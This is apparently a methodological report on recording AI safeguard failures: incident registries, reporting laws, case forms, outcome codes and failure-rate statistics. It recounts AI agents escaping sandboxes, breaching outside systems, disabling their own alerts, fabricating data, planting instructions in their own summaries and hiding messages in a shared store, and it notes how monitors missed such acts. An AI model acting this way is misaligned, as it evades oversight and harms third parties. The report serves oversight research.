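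OpenAI's breakout of spring 2026 might have stopped at the disclosure filter if Reuters hadn't reported it. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) describes the event as an unreported breakout that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays an early September Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and kept the breakout hidden while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. If so, the leadership learned of it only in the summer, although other staff may have noticed sooner. Attribution also caused a problem, because OpenAI knew that its AI was responsible but saw the event as a research finding, whereas it had handled Hugging Face as a security incident. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation. The case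 could still fail the scope test, depending on whether an editor sees harm in what the agents did to the wiki.

Other cases never get that far. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. A content filter's failures in a minority language could go unnoticed for much the same reasons.

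### Merging duplicates

A prominent failure can appear in every source, so a compiler who adds the lists together will count it several times. Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates for their registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. They linked candidates that shared an identifier, a source or a quotation, that matched in vendor and date, or that had similar titles, and a human curator checked every proposed link. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left the 487 records. They also kept a map from each candidate to its final record, so a reader who disagrees with a merge can undo it. They set aside another 52 leads whose sources they couldn't retrieve and left them out of every statistic.

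The registry gives each event one record, however many articles or victims it has. A campaign that spreads hundreds of malicious files also gets one record. A security flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of real harm. The AI Incident Database similarly treats a later lawsuit or regulator's notice as part of the original incident, but its editors may keep separate records for a campaign and for one notable event within it. Anyone who combines the two collections has to choose one of these rules, or they will count the notable event twice.

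A safeguard's record counts demands, meaning the times the safeguard was called on to work, and a single campaign may have tested the same filter thousands of times. The compiler should keep one record for the campaign and write the number of attempts beside it, if it is known.

Epidemiologists can sometimes use duplicates to estimate how many cases they have missed. Suppose one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list includes 40 percent of the cases on the first. If the lists are independent, its 80 cases are presumably also 40 percent of all cases, which makes the total 200, with 60 on neither list. Kumar and colleagues say that their duplicates cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found, because their sources overlap and are not a random sample. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers will mostly contain the same cases, so this method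 would underestimate how many are missing.

Aviation's incident records are more complete than AI's. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone provided 7 percent of the reports and added detail to another 7 percent. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues can say only that news-based databases capture a fraction of the harm.

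Kumar and colleagues also sort their records by disclosure route, and the share with real harm varies enormously:

| Disclosure route | Records | Records with real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild (somebody observed an actual attack or attempt) | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure (the system went wrong with no attacker involved) | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure (a finder reported a weakness in a product) | 199 | 2 | 1% |
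| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The overall 38 percent mainly reflects the mix of disclosure routes in the registry. Without the responsible disclosures, it would be 63 percent, even though the agents' behavior would be the same. A few publishers also have a large influence. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24 percent of the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action. When they excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, the share rose to 40 percent.

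A vendor that invites researchers to look for weaknesses will collect many entries in the third row. It will seem to have more incidents than a vendor that ignores researchers, or a smaller share of harmful ones, depending on which figure the reader picks. It is safer to compare cases that became public by the same route. The registry's labels are not ideal for this because they combine how a case surfaced with whether an attacker caused it. A safety failure gets the same label whether the developer admitted it or a newspaper uncovered it, although the two cases support quite different estimates of how many more remain hidden. A performance record should have one field for the cause and another for who made the case public.

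### What developers must report

Laws could fill some of the gaps. Five provisions matter most for general-purpose models and the systems built on them:

| Provision | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (makers of the most powerful models), to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
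| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the state | Critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
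| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | With the high-risk duties, from December 2027 |

The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so Article 73 should have little effect before then. Wei and Heim also list China, which since August 2023 has required providers of generative AI to report "illegal content", rather than failures, to the government.

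California's definition decides most American cases, since New York adopted it and Illinois has nearly the same one. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four parts. A critical safety incident is:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
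- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most of the containment failures of 2026 do not fit easily into any part of the definition. An agent that escapes its sandbox and reads a stranger's files has arguably slipped out of control, but it has not caused the death or injury that the loss-of-control part requires. Only the deception part requires no actual harm. It exempts tests "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. Many of the escapes happened during tests, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to do that, so the exemption may not apply. Even then, the agent must have deceived its developer, which breaking into somebody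 else's server does not require, and the event must point to a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November 2026, found that no breakout had clearly met the definition.

The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to Fischer and Presta, the Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside all four categories. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

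OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident, so the first real test of Article 55 may concern how much a developer must disclose as well as whether it must disclose anything. OpenAI's separate commitment to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI complicates its position. When the spring breakout came to light, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and The Next Web replied that OpenAI is a full signatory to the code. The code's safety chapter, which has applied since August 2025, sets deadlines that start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for some other serious harms. It is still unclear whether the wiki hack was serious enough to count.

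Broader definitions would help regulators more than they would help anyone compiling a public record. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither California's law nor New York's requires public disclosure. In the EU, reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

### OpenAI's disclosure process

Outsiders depend on developers to volunteer information about failures that no law covers. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI promised a framework for reporting breakouts, and later that month it announced one. According to Asianet Newsable, citing Axios, any employee can now flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, particularly those involving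 other organisations, can take longer.

OpenAI published accounts of six incidents with the announcement, the earliest from the previous October. In one, an unreleased model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into 27 of its own context summaries (notes a model uses to continue a long task), including directions to ignore messages from the developer. Another model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys, failed to get the data it was looking for and made up earnings figures. Models in separate training runs, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used an internal software store as a message board.

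Few of these cases would have reached the public any other way. They happened inside OpenAI, with no obvious victim to complain, and the AI Incident Database would probably class most of them as issues, not incidents. But OpenAI's staff decide what to flag, and its teams decide which track each case belongs on. A breach of someone else's systems would most likely end up on the slowest track, which has no published deadline.

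The backlog may be very large. Axios has reported that laboratories were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many times the number of entries in the Agent Incident Registry. Some of these episodes may turn out to be nothing, so the figure is weak evidence of how often safeguards fail. But it suggests that the number of published cases will depend heavily on how quickly laboratories review episodes and how much they choose to release. OpenAI's count will probably jump from September 2026 even if its models behave as they did before, so it would help to mark that month on any chart of incidents over time.

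## How to record what each safeguard did in an incident

Each case on the list needs a statement of what the safeguards were supposed to withstand and a separate form that records what each of them did. The statement should come first, because it is hard to write fairly after reading the form.

### Start with the design basis

A compiler should write down the design basis of each safeguard, meaning the conditions it was designed to handle, before reading how the incident ended. For example, if eighty centimetres of water came over a flood board and nobody had set a figure beforehand for the flood it should hold back, one person who knows the outcome can argue that the board was never meant for such a flood. Another can argue that any sensible builder would have planned for it, and neither can prove the other wrong.

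A usable statement of a safeguard's design basis specifies the hazard, the actor, the severity, the duration and the exclusions. An invented statement for a chatbot's weapons filter might read, "The filter stops a person with no laboratory training (actor) from getting working instructions for a known nerve agent (hazard), even if that person makes 200 attempts with publicly known methods (severity) over a month (duration). It does not cover stolen copies of the model or customers with approved access (exclusions)." A coder can then classify most cases as inside or outside the design basis. An amateur who got through on the fortieth try would be inside it, and a state laboratory with a stolen copy would be outside.

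Developers publish something close to this for their most dangerous hazards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. The table compares these thresholds and levels with the five parts.

| Part | CB-1 | CB-2 | High (cyber) | Critical (cyber) |
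|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Significant help with known weapons | Significant help with novel weapons | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of security flaws | Working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Actor | People with basic technical training | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Not named | Not named |
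| Severity | Catastrophic damage | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | The same |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exclusions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's two thresholds describe the actor better, and OpenAI's two are more exact about the size of the harm. The deeper problem is that all four describe what a model could do without safeguards. A developer can use them to decide when to add protection. Anthropic's main safeguard for CB-1 is a set of filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical. None of these thresholds or requirements specifies how many attempts a filter should withstand, so they can't be used to decide whether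 an amateur who got through after three weeks of trying was within the filter's design basis or beyond it.

The wording of safety rules also changes. In August 2026 OpenAI called its safety rulebook outdated and said it was rewriting all of it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A coder should use the version in force on the day of the incident and write that version's date on the form.

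The same overhaul produced a better example. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are supposed to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they have to pause the training run or test immediately. The statement is narrow and leaves "worrying" undefined, but it sets time limits, so an outsider with the right timestamps can check whether OpenAI met them.

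Many safeguards have no published statement of what they were designed to handle. The coder should then write "none published" and look for the nearest substitute among documents that predate the incident, such as a system card, a usage policy or a sales page that promises a certain protection. The coder should label anything taken from these "inferred" and include the sentence it rests on. If the documents support both a narrow and a broad reading, the form should include both. If they support neither, the coder should leave open whether the incident demanded more than the safeguard was designed to handle. The developer's explanation after the incident is a poor substitute, even if it is honest, because the developer already knew what had gone wrong when describing what it had planned for.

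### The case form

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact model release, and the version or date of each safeguard around it |
| Configuration | The settings on the day, including the developer's standing instructions to the model and any changes a customer made |
| Permissions | What the system could reach and do without asking anyone |
| Trigger | An attacker, an ordinary request, or the system's own action with no attacker involved |
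| Severity of the demand | How hard it pressed on the safeguards: skill, number of attempts, time spent |
| Design basis | The statement, its date, and whether it is published or inferred |
| Layers | An outcome code for each safeguard, with the evidence for it |
| Times | Onset, detection, response and stop |
| Harm | What happened and to whom, or "none reported" |
| Source | Who says so, how the case became public, and a quotation for each important entry |
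| Confidence | High, medium or low, with the reason |

Severity and harm need separate rows because an attack's sophistication doesn't determine how much damage it does. For permissions, the form should record what the product was allowed to do on the day of the incident, rather than the most it can do, which is what its advertising describes. Kumar and colleagues apply this rule to autonomy in their Agent Incident Registry. They class the Replit agent that deleted a database as semi-autonomous because it issued commands without approval for each one, but within a job the user had given it. Public sources rarely give more detail than that. The registry has a field for the access that an agent's tools had, and it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records.

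The times need definitions. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, doesn't define them, so "end" could mean the day the harm ceased or the day somebody repaired the system. On this form, onset is the first moment the safeguard had something to stop, detection is the first alert or report, response is the first action by a person, and stop is when the dangerous activity ceased, whether or not anyone had fixed the cause. Sidhu and colleagues also describe marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, which is a simple way to record doubt.

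An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026, OpenAI noticed on 11 August, and the government heard on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI therefore took 30 days to tell the victim if the count starts at detection, or 84 if it starts at onset. The 84-day figure combines a 54-day delay in monitoring with a 30-day delay by management.

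### The logs behind the form

Outsiders can fill in perhaps half of these fields from public accounts. The rest require logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the logs an investigator needs, which fall into three groups.

Activity logs record all of the system's inputs and outputs, including the prompts, the web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions, with a timestamp for each. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, including the filters, and each part needs its own log. Separate logs matter most for assigning outcome codes. A transcript may show that the model gave a harmful answer, but only the filter's log shows whether the filter checked that answer and let it through, or never received it.

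System records include the exact version, the random settings used in the run, and a log of changes to the model and the software around it. Investigators can use the log to explain a failure that no single change seems to account for. After a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Investigators may also need the same version of the system to re-run an incident, so developers would have to keep it.

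Tool records show which tools the agent had, what it tried to do with them, how it got access, and what state they were in before and after. Some of this never appears in the agent's own log. For example, a browsing agent's log consists of screenshots, which won't show what somebody agreed to in an earlier session.

An agent's written reasoning is often the only evidence of why it did something, but Fortune notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. A coder can use it to explain an outcome, but should base the outcome code on what the system did.

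Full logs contain private conversations, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that published reports include a redacted version while the developer keeps the complete one for investigators. This works only if the developer still has the logs. At the time of that study, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers an agreement to store nothing. Under the 30-day default, somebody has to notice an incident within 30 days, and the Medicare breach took 54 days to notice.

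### Choosing an outcome code

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Held | The layer did its job on this demand, within its time limit if it has one |
| Failed | The layer was in place and running, and it missed the hazard or did not act |
| Partly worked | The layer acted, but too late or incompletely |
| Switched off | Somebody or something had disabled the layer |
| Absent | A source establishes that no such layer was there |
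| Unknown | The sources do not settle what the layer did |

"Unknown" will be by far the most common entry. Kumar and colleagues found no information about what the safeguards did in the sources for 390 of their 487 records (80 percent). They treat this information as missing and exclude all safeguard outcomes from their statistics. Recording these cases as having no safeguards would make it appear that most agents ran without protection.

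Suppose that 20 of the 97 records with a stated outcome described a safeguard that held (the 20 is invented). That is 21 percent of those records. Across all 487 records, the share would be 4 percent if none of the 390 without a stated outcome involved a working safeguard, and 84 percent if all of them did. The records therefore support only a range of 4 to 84 percent, and a compiler would need more evidence to narrow it.

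Even a detailed technical account can leave it unclear what one layer of safeguards did. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without anyone clicking on the message. The software around the model caught neither the hidden instructions on the way in nor the private data on the way out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that Microsoft has not published the design of that software. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a filter missed the email, which would be a failure, or no suitable filter existed, which would be an absence and call for a different repair.

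Recording a safeguard as "absent" requires positive evidence, which sometimes comes from the developer. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude had internet access and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it some. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The form records the layers separately from the cause, so the network barrier is recorded as absent even though Anthropic may well be right about the cause. A note should add that the operators believed the barrier was there.

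A safeguard that someone switched off on purpose has not failed. Developers routinely switch safeguards off to see what a model can do, as Anthropic did in two tests of Claude Opus 5.5 that Tom's Hardware describes. The form should record who switched the safeguard off. If the agent did, as when one at OpenAI disabled its own security alerts, the alerts get the code "switched off", and the protection that was supposed to keep the agent away from the controls gets a separate line. Otherwise, an agent could disable every alert without any failure being recorded. The code on that line is "failed" if the protection existed and "absent" if the source says there was none.

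The hardest part of coding an incident is keeping luck from counting as a safeguard's success. OpenAI once replayed a set of situations in which an internal model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring in place. The monitor caught many more of the bad actions than before. The actions it missed included a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end, but the command timed out and never ran, IT Brief UK reports. The replay belongs with test results, since nobody was relying on the monitor at the time, but the same thing can happen in live use. In such a case, the coder records the harm as "none" and the monitor as "failed", even though someone looking only at the damage would mark it a success. The timeout counts as a safeguard only if somebody had set it for that purpose.

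OpenAI's reviewers seem to have made this mistake. According to Mediafax, the company found after an escape in September 2026 that, when reading alerts, it had sometimes concluded that an agent had failed to reach the outside because the agent didn't get the information it wanted. The requests had in fact left the closed environment.

### Two coders

Two people should code each case from the same documents without seeing each other's answers. Midé and DNV reviewed much the same blowouts but agreed on only three of their five preventer failures, and AI incidents are often less well documented than blowouts. In the Agent Incident Registry, a second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels. This kind of check catches slips but can't show how often two people would independently reach the same answer, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure.

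The figure also needs care when most entries are "unknown". Suppose each coder marks 80 percent of the layers "unknown" and 20 percent "known", and does so at random. They will both choose "unknown" 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose "known" 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68 percent of layers without having read anything. A common correction subtracts this chance agreement:

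agreement beyond chance = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If the two real coders agree on 80 percent of layers, the corrected figure is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An 80 percent match is therefore rather weak in this case. The compiler should publish the corrected figure, preferably with a second one for only the layers that both coders thought they could judge.

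A registry should record disagreements that coders can't resolve through discussion. Kumar and colleagues flag 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent itself acted. By their labels, real harm occurred in 33 percent of the cases in which the agent itself acted. Depending on how the debatable records are labelled, that share ranges from 27 to 42 percent. A reader who distrusts the coders can use this range, which couldn't be calculated if the registry had kept only the final labels.

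### A worked case: 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training sent a question to a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no live internet access. The model was working on a search task and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. When its searches found nothing useful, it began testing the limits of its network access. OpenAI published an incident report five days later. The entries below are based on press accounts of that report.

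| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | An unreleased research model; safeguards as upgraded since August 2026; exact versions unknown |
| Configuration | Training on a search task, with a stored copy of the web |
| Permissions | A search tool and the ability to run code; full list unknown |
| Trigger | The model's own action after its searches failed; no attacker |
| Severity of the demand | Repeated attempts by a highly capable model; 19 questions reached the chatbot |
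| Harm | None reported beyond the unauthorised contact |
| Source | The developer's own report, through the press |
| Confidence | Medium |

Confidence is medium because this record rests on secondary reports, and medium is the highest rating Kumar and colleagues' registry allows for such records. The limit suits this case. The press accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ slightly on the times. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, puts the alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, while Tom's Hardware says within 15 minutes. OpenAI is also the only witness to most of the incident.

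The count of 19 comes from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, which describes one trial question and 18 requests for help with the task. The article also gives the design basis. In its safety case, a written argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI assumed that the model had no way onto the live internet and that the monitor would catch any attempt that got through. These assumptions identify a hazard and, by implication, an actor, but no severity, duration or exclusions, so they don't show how persistent or skilled a model the barrier was meant to contain. OpenAI also quoted them only after the incident, so they are weaker evidence than the monitoring standard it announced in August.

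| Layer | What it did | Time after first successful query | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web proxy (a gateway that screens web traffic) | Blocked a direct request to the chatbot | Before it | Held |
| Network filter on the other route | Let the queries through | 0 | Failed |
| Monitor | Raised an alert | 12 to 15 minutes | Held |
| Human review | A staff member acknowledged the alert | 15 to 18 minutes | Held |
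| Automatic shutdown | Did not stop the run | – | Failed |
| Manual shutdown | Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert | About 2 hours 45 minutes | Partly worked |

The proxy's success adds less than it seems to, because the proxy and the filter guarded different routes and the proxy gave no protection on the filter's route. A compiler could record them separately, as one success and one failure, or together, as a single network barrier that failed. Either treatment is defensible if the compiler chooses it before reading the outcome. OpenAI's repair did create successive layers. Mediafax reports that the company now blocks this kind of access at two independent levels, either of which should be enough on its own.

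By the August standard, the alert was timely but the shutdown was about two hours late. The teams had to pause the run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the alert, and they took about 150 minutes to stop it. A strict coder could therefore mark the manual shutdown "failed". "Partly worked" seems fairer because nothing else ended the run, provided the form also records the delay. The human review is coded "held" only because the table defines that layer as somebody looking at the alert. The code would be different if the layer also included deciding what to do.

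The automatic shutdown failed whatever the cause, but the cause affects what needs repair. Stan reports only that the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected. The switch may have been faulty, or it may act only on alerts above a certain severity and the monitor may have rated this one too low. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found such misratings in other cases, but that doesn't establish one here. The form should list the cause as "unknown" and note that the shutdown depends on the monitor.

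Those other cases need their own records. OpenAI discovered that agents had reached outside services by the same route before, and that its monitoring had not flagged every case as seriously as it should have. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. A performance record should count these cases separately, with a shared label for the common weakness, because the monitor behaved differently from case to case. Combining them all into the 20 September record would credit the monitor with one success and leave out its misses.

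The boundaries of the event may still change. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about it. This belongs in a separate record with low confidence and nearly every layer marked "unknown", and a coder should revisit it if OpenAI publishes more. If the form keeps a dated history of changes, the coder can update the record while keeping the first version visible.

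## How to count successes and estimate a failure rate

Completed case forms give the number of failures, but a failure rate also requires the number of times the safeguard was needed. Developers rarely publish that number. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the failures, detection may have improved, or use may have doubled. The count can't show which of these happened, and a regulator would respond differently to each.

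Self-driving cars are an exception, because American regulators can find out both how many crashes occur and how many miles the cars drive. Hiring software is more typical. An estimated 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use systems that track job applicants, according to a report that Santoro cites, but nobody counts the individual decisions that AI shapes.

### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a chatbot has a million users who have 20 million conversations in a month. In 2,000 of those conversations, somebody asks for help with a weapon, and the filter misses 40. That is one failure per 25,000 users, per 500,000 conversations or per 50 weapon requests. If another million people join and chat just as much, but only about cooking, the failure rates per user and per conversation halve, even though the filter still misses one in 50 weapon requests.

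| Denominator | Why people use it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Companies often announce it | How much each person uses the system, and for what |
| Conversations | Chat services log them | Length: one question counts the same as thousands of messages, although some models get worse in long conversations |
| Agent runs | Testers can count them easily | How many runs gave the safeguard anything to stop, and how often an agent tried again within a run |
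| Hours | It suits equipment that runs continuously, such as generators | How much an agent does in an hour, which rises as models get faster |
| True demands | It comes closest to the safeguard's own performance | How often demands arise, and any demand that nobody recognised |

A buyer judging the filter needs the failure rate per demand, but a health ministry estimating how much harm to expect may prefer the rate per user, because it also reflects how often people ask.

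Hospitals face the same choice of what to count. Santoro suggests that they could count every AI output, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. One stay can produce hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees, so counting outputs instead of stays could make the same harms look hundreds of times rarer. Decisions would be a better unit, but most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI.

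For agents, the number of runs can be much larger than the number of demands. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested controls on agents that develop financial trading strategies. In 22 of the 30 tasks in one test, the agent made a request that the control was meant to stop. All 22 requests succeeded without the control, and none succeeded with it. The failure rate without the control is therefore 73 percent if divided by tasks and 100 percent if divided by requests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, a gate against destructive operations blocked something in only 5 of 90 steps. No agent got past the gate, but most of the steps are no evidence about it, because the agents attempted nothing for it to block.

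Analysts can sometimes estimate demands that nobody has counted. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support. OpenAI has said that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to all American chatbot users and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's figures on how well its models respond to estimate that 2.4 million of these conversations had a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimated number of bad responses rose by about 70 percent, even though the rate fell from 60 percent to 33 percent.

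The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's measurements of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues apply to every other company's chatbot. OpenAI made those measurements on especially challenging conversations, so both rates may be too high. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59 percent probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 percent probability that both grew. They leave the remaining 32 percent unclassified.

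### How far a small count can mislead

Even with the right denominator, chance affects the result. Suppose that a limit on an agent fails in 10 of 122 runs, the numbers in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The observed rate is 8.2 percent, but a limit with a true rate of 6 or 12 percent could easily have produced the same count. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well:

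centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of demands, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95 percent interval. With p = 0.082 and n = 122, the centre is 9.5 percent and the margin is 5.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 4.5 to 14 percent. Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, which puts the observed rate in the middle and uses only the first term under the square root. That formula is unreliable for rare failures. If a safeguard never fails in ten demands, the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that ten successes prove the safeguard perfect.

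When a safeguard has no recorded failures, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for q gives roughly 3 ÷ n. A safeguard with no failures in 300 demands could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1 percent. The gate in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* appears to fail in at most about 3 percent of cases if one counts 90 steps. With only 5 demands, the rule is too rough, and solving the equation exactly gives an upper limit of 45 percent.

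A statement that nothing went wrong is therefore hard to use without a count. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access to an internal model, but does not give the number of runs. Zero failures in 300 demands would be consistent with a failure rate of 1 percent, and zero in 30,000 with a rate of 0.01 percent. The statement also covers only what OpenAI noticed.

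Both formulas assume that the demands are independent and resemble the ones a reader cares about. Ten copies of the same attack give much less information than ten different attacks, and no formula can correct for a developer publishing only some of the results.

### What selective disclosure does to a rate

News reports and public databases contain a far larger share of the failures than of the successes. If q is the true failure rate, f is the share of failures that become public and s is the share of successes that do, then:

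observed failure rate = qf ÷ (qf + (1 − q)s)

A safeguard that faces 10,000 demands and fails in 1 percent of them has 100 failures and 9,900 successes. If half the failures become public but only 1 percent of the successes do, the record contains 50 failures and 99 successes. Dividing the recorded failures by all recorded cases gives a failure rate of 34 percent. The table shows the results for the same safeguard when different shares of failures and successes become public.

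| Failures made public | Successes made public | What the record contains | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50 failures, 99 successes | 34% |
| 50% | 10% | 50 failures, 990 successes | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 5 failures, 99 successes | 4.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 failures, 4,950 successes | 1.0% |
| 5% | 50% | 5 failures, 4,950 successes | 0.1% |

A developer can lower its observed failure rate from 34 to 4.8 percent either by publishing ten times as many successes or by hiding nine-tenths of the failures it used to disclose. Both changes produce the same rate, so readers can't tell from the rate alone whether the developer has become more open.

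The distortion depends only on the ratio of f to s. A compiler who can estimate that ratio can calculate the true failure rate from the recorded one. A recorded failure rate of 34 percent implies a true rate of 1 percent if failures are 50 times as likely as successes to become public, but about 9 percent if they are only 5 times as likely. Nobody has good estimates of this ratio for AI, so a compiler should publish the true rate implied by each of several plausible ratios.

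Companies that announce a safeguard, by contrast, tend to select its successes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is about an automatic check that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent, so that users don't have to. It describes three dangerous actions that the check stopped inside Anthropic, including an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units, but no individual action that the check let through. The three cases show that the safeguard can work, but not how often it does. The same article has better evidence for estimating that, which comes from deliberately looking for failures.

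### Finding the failures nobody noticed

A monitor's own log makes the monitor look better than it is, because a dangerous action it missed looks the same in the log as a harmless one it correctly ignored. There are several ways to find out how many missed actions the log contains.

One way to estimate how many dangerous actions a monitor missed is to check a random sample of the actions it did not flag. Suppose a monitor looks at a million actions and flags 1,000, of which 600 turn out to be dangerous. Reviewers then examine 3,000 of the other 999,000 and find three dangerous ones, or 0.1 percent, which suggests about 1,000 misses overall. The monitor would have caught 600 of 1,600 dangerous actions, or 38 percent. Because the estimate of misses is based on only three cases, its 95 percent Wilson interval is wide, from about 340 to 2,900, so the monitor may have caught anywhere from 17 to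 64 percent. Reviewers can narrow the range without reading more actions by sampling more heavily from those the monitor rated almost suspicious enough to flag, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

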